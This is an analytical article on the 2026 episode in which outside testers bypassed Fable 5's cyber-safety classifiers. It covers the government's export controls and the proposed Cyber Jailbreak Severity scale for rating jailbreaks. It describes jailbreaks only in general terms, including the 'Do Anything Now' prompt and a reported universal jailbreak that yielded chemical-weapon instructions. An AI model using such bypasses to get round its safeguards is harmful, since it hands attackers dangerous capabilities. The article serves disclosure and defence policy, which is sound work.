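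The remaining evidence comes from CAISI, the government's testing centre. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI independently verified the 99 percent figure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't say this. If CAISI did think the original safeguards were that strong, the decision to impose controls is harder to explain, although safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a specific weakness. The public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's conclusions.

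### A narrow bypass treated as proof of danger

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with senior officials that Amazon had found a narrow bypass and not a full jailbreak, which would be much broader, according to IBTimes UK. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives "Do Anything Now" as an example of a universal jailbreak. Users of the first version of ChatGPT could add that prompt to almost any request, including ones about hacking, weapons or sexual content, and get an answer. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the time it returned, according to Anthropic, although the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator had claimed to have jailbroken it.

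The best-known outside expert to take this side was Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who built Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report flaws. Moussouris had read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's reaction went far beyond what it justified. According to Moussouris, the researchers had asked the questions that defenders normally ask, and the model had done what it was meant to do. Although Anthropic had supplied the report, Moussouris was able to judge it directly, which most commentators could not.

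The form of the controls also supports this reading. They were based on nationality, so they would not have stopped an American criminal from using the technique, and they took the model away from defenders along with everyone else. They also covered Mythos 5, whose users were trusted partners with no need to get past Fable 5's classifiers.

White House officials reportedly demanded that Anthropic block all jailbreaks before Fable 5 could return. *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) summarises Wired's reporting that security experts considered this impossible. A mathematical proof published in June by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, supports their view. It shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, as Resilient Cyber explains.

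The proof rules out a fully robust model, but it doesn't show that a bypass will be easy to find or will unlock anything dangerous. Regulators therefore need a way to decide which bypasses matter. The government seems to have eventually accepted this, since it lifted the controls while Anthropic was still saying that probably no model could ever be fully robust.

### Any bypass as a warning

The other reading starts from what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so its classifiers were one of the main safeguards keeping the public from using that ability. If outsiders got past them within days of the release, it was reasonable to wonder how much more a determined attacker could find in a month.

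An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Models at that level or above would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could make sure its defences were ready. On this view, it doesn't matter much that Haiku 4.5 could find the same flaws, because someone who bypasses its safeguards gains access only to Haiku 4.5's capabilities. The jailbreak prompted the government to act, but the government judged which models were threats by their overall capability.

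Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Anthropic's side says the company got 90 minutes and no details. Both accounts come from people with a reason to blame the other party.

Independent researchers have supported part of this reading. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous if they target high-risk subjects, citing the Fable 5 case as an example. They also note that researchers have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models, including one that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before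 release. He and Barton-Cooper propose a better system for reporting jailbreaks, but do not say that the government was right to impose export controls.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how often a sound set of safeguards has minor holes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Fable 5 has a serious weakness waiting to be found. If it does, testers have a 90 percent chance of finding at least a minor bypass in the first week. If it doesn't, they still have a 60 percent chance, because even good classifiers make small mistakes. After testers report a minor bypass, the chance of a serious weakness is:

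(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 27 percent

The report barely changes the estimate. But if sound safeguards have minor holes only 10 percent of the time, the same calculation gives about 69 percent, and the report is alarming. Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks of any model, which supports the lower estimate. It also gave Fable 5 an unusually wide safety margin, so a bypass could reach some blocked content without reaching anything harmful.

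Even a 27 percent chance of a serious weakness might justify a pause if the possible damage were large enough. But the official's estimate was already 20 percent before the report, and someone who found that tolerable on 9 June needs a good reason to find 27 percent intolerable on 12 June. A cautious government would have been more consistent if it had objected before the release, when it reportedly had several opportunities.

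The public evidence fits the first reading better. No one has shown that the technique gave an attacker anything new, and the model returned after less than three weeks, which suggests that the government did not find a deep flaw. The second reading is still right about the general problem. Anthropic chose to deploy an exceptionally capable model behind safeguards it knew were imperfect, and outsiders had no agreed way to tell a trivial weakness from a serious one.

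Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned first because the government could approve its users one organisation at a time. Fable 5, which anybody could use, had to wait until the government was satisfied with its protections.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with the government's testers, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. One person told Axios that the episode had created "a de-facto licensing regime". Ten days earlier, an executive order had ruled out using its voluntary framework for licensing.

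### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

As a longer-term response, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It published an early draft of this Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after Fable 5's return. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

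Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of a domain expert, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that mixes good answers with bad ones scores lower, since the attacker still needs the expertise to tell them apart.
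- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A published one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted person is keeping secret gets 0.

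The first axis, capability gain, concerns expertise in hacking, while the third, ease of weaponization, concerns expertise in prompting AI models. A jailbreak might be very hard to perform and still help an expert hacker enormously.

Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software, if nobody can fix it soon, or if it gets worse when combined with another jailbreak.

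Scoring starts with capability gain and stops at CJS-0 if there is none. So a jailbreak that finds the Log4Shell flaw would have rated as severe in December 2021 but rates CJS-0 today, even if it is public and works on the first try.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would also be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could produce the same results. The scale is sensible, but Anthropic designed it during the dispute, and this rating supports Anthropic's position.

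### Why adding the scores makes some sense

Adding up such different things looks arbitrary. One defence is that the harm from a jailbreak is roughly a product: how much each use helps, times how many tasks it helps with, times how many people can manage to use it. Logarithms turn a product into a sum:

log(a × b × c) = log a + log b + log c

If each extra point on an axis multiplies the harm by about the same factor, adding the points is correct, and each level of the total represents several times more harm than the last. Anthropic describes its scale as logarithmic in spirit. The stopping rule is consistent with this. If the help is zero, the product is zero whatever the other factors are, but zero has no logarithm, so a sum of points can't represent it and the scale needs a separate rule.

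The weakness is at the boundary. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, and take three invented jailbreaks.

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: expert-level help, but hard to perform and secret | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| B: slightly better than free tools, easy, public, works on everything | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| C: the same as B, but no better than free tools | 0 | – | – | – | CJS-0 |

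B and C are almost the same jailbreak, yet B gets 13 points out of 16 and C gets the lowest rating on the scale. The difference comes from whether the assessor gives 0 or 1 for capability gain, which is a matter of judgement. A developer and a government that disagreed slightly about this score could end up almost as far apart as they were in June.

A different problem is that B gets more than twice as many points as A, even though a state intelligence service would be far more interested in A and has the skill and patience to use it. The scoring is reasonable for someone worried about petty crime. Assessors can raise A's level at their discretion, but only if they notice the problem and want to.

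### Other weak points

Scores on this scale depend on a baseline, which is hard to choose. If a developer counts every rival model as an existing tool, including models whose own safeguards would block the attacker, it will underestimate the capability gain. And as all models improve, the same jailbreak's score will fall towards zero, even though the jailbreak is just as useful to a criminal. The lower score is correct for deciding how urgently to fix one product, but it doesn't mean that attackers have become less dangerous.

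The discoverability axis could also give researchers an incentive to publish jailbreaks. A jailbreak that a researcher reports privately and keeps secret scores 0 on this axis, so the developer may treat it as less urgent. The researcher could raise the score to the maximum by posting the technique online. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that frustrated researchers already publish flaws to force a quick fix. A developer could weaken this incentive by scoring each private report as if the technique were public and using that score to set the deadline for a fix.

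Resilient Cyber compares the scale with the system it was modelled on, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave the industry a common language, but many organisations used the score alone to decide what to fix first. The score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. Research cited by Resilient Cyber found that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random, and CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based rules for federal agencies with a method that considers more context.

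A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way. A technique that is a nuisance on a customer service chatbot is an emergency on an agent that can change a hospital's live systems, yet its CJS level would be the same for both. Each organisation would have to work out the difference itself, and Resilient Cyber doubts that most will. Anthropic does mention active exploitation in one place, as a feature of the most severe cases, to which it promises an immediate response.

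The most serious objection is that developers would score their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a developer has good reason to understate a jailbreak, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. The rule against lowering a provisional level offers little protection, since a developer that wants a low total can give low scores from the start. Some developers don't score reported jailbreaks at all. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

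They support the CJS scale anyway and want an independent clearinghouse to do the grading. It would accept reports all year, assess them with outside specialists, tell every affected developer at once, and allow publication after developers have had a limited time to make repairs. They model this on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. They suggest that, until such a body exists, researchers should be able to appeal to an independent expert, and developers should publish how often they override the expert's view. Resilient Cyber would prefer to put the scale under an existing industry body such as OWASP, which is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project.

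An outside grader would still have to judge capability gain, but the company with the most to lose would no longer make the decision. The grader would need access to competing models and to the model without its safeguards to check a claim like the one Anthropic made about the Amazon report. CAISI already has some of that access, but in a dispute between a developer and the US government, a grader outside both would be more convincing.

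The scale covers only cyberattacks, and so does the reporting channel that Anthropic opened for Fable 5. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic still accepts reports only from approved participants who agree not to disclose their findings without its consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure more than the size of the risk, which seems plausible given what happened in June.

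### Later versions

By November, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade association, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

A proposal from the Forum could spread faster than one from a single company, because the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the Forum represents the companies whose models would be rated, so the question of independence remains open. The proposal also can't make a government accept a rating. If the scale had existed in June, Anthropic could have told officials that the Amazon finding was CJS-0, but they could still have replied that a model at Mythos level was too dangerous to have any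 holes.
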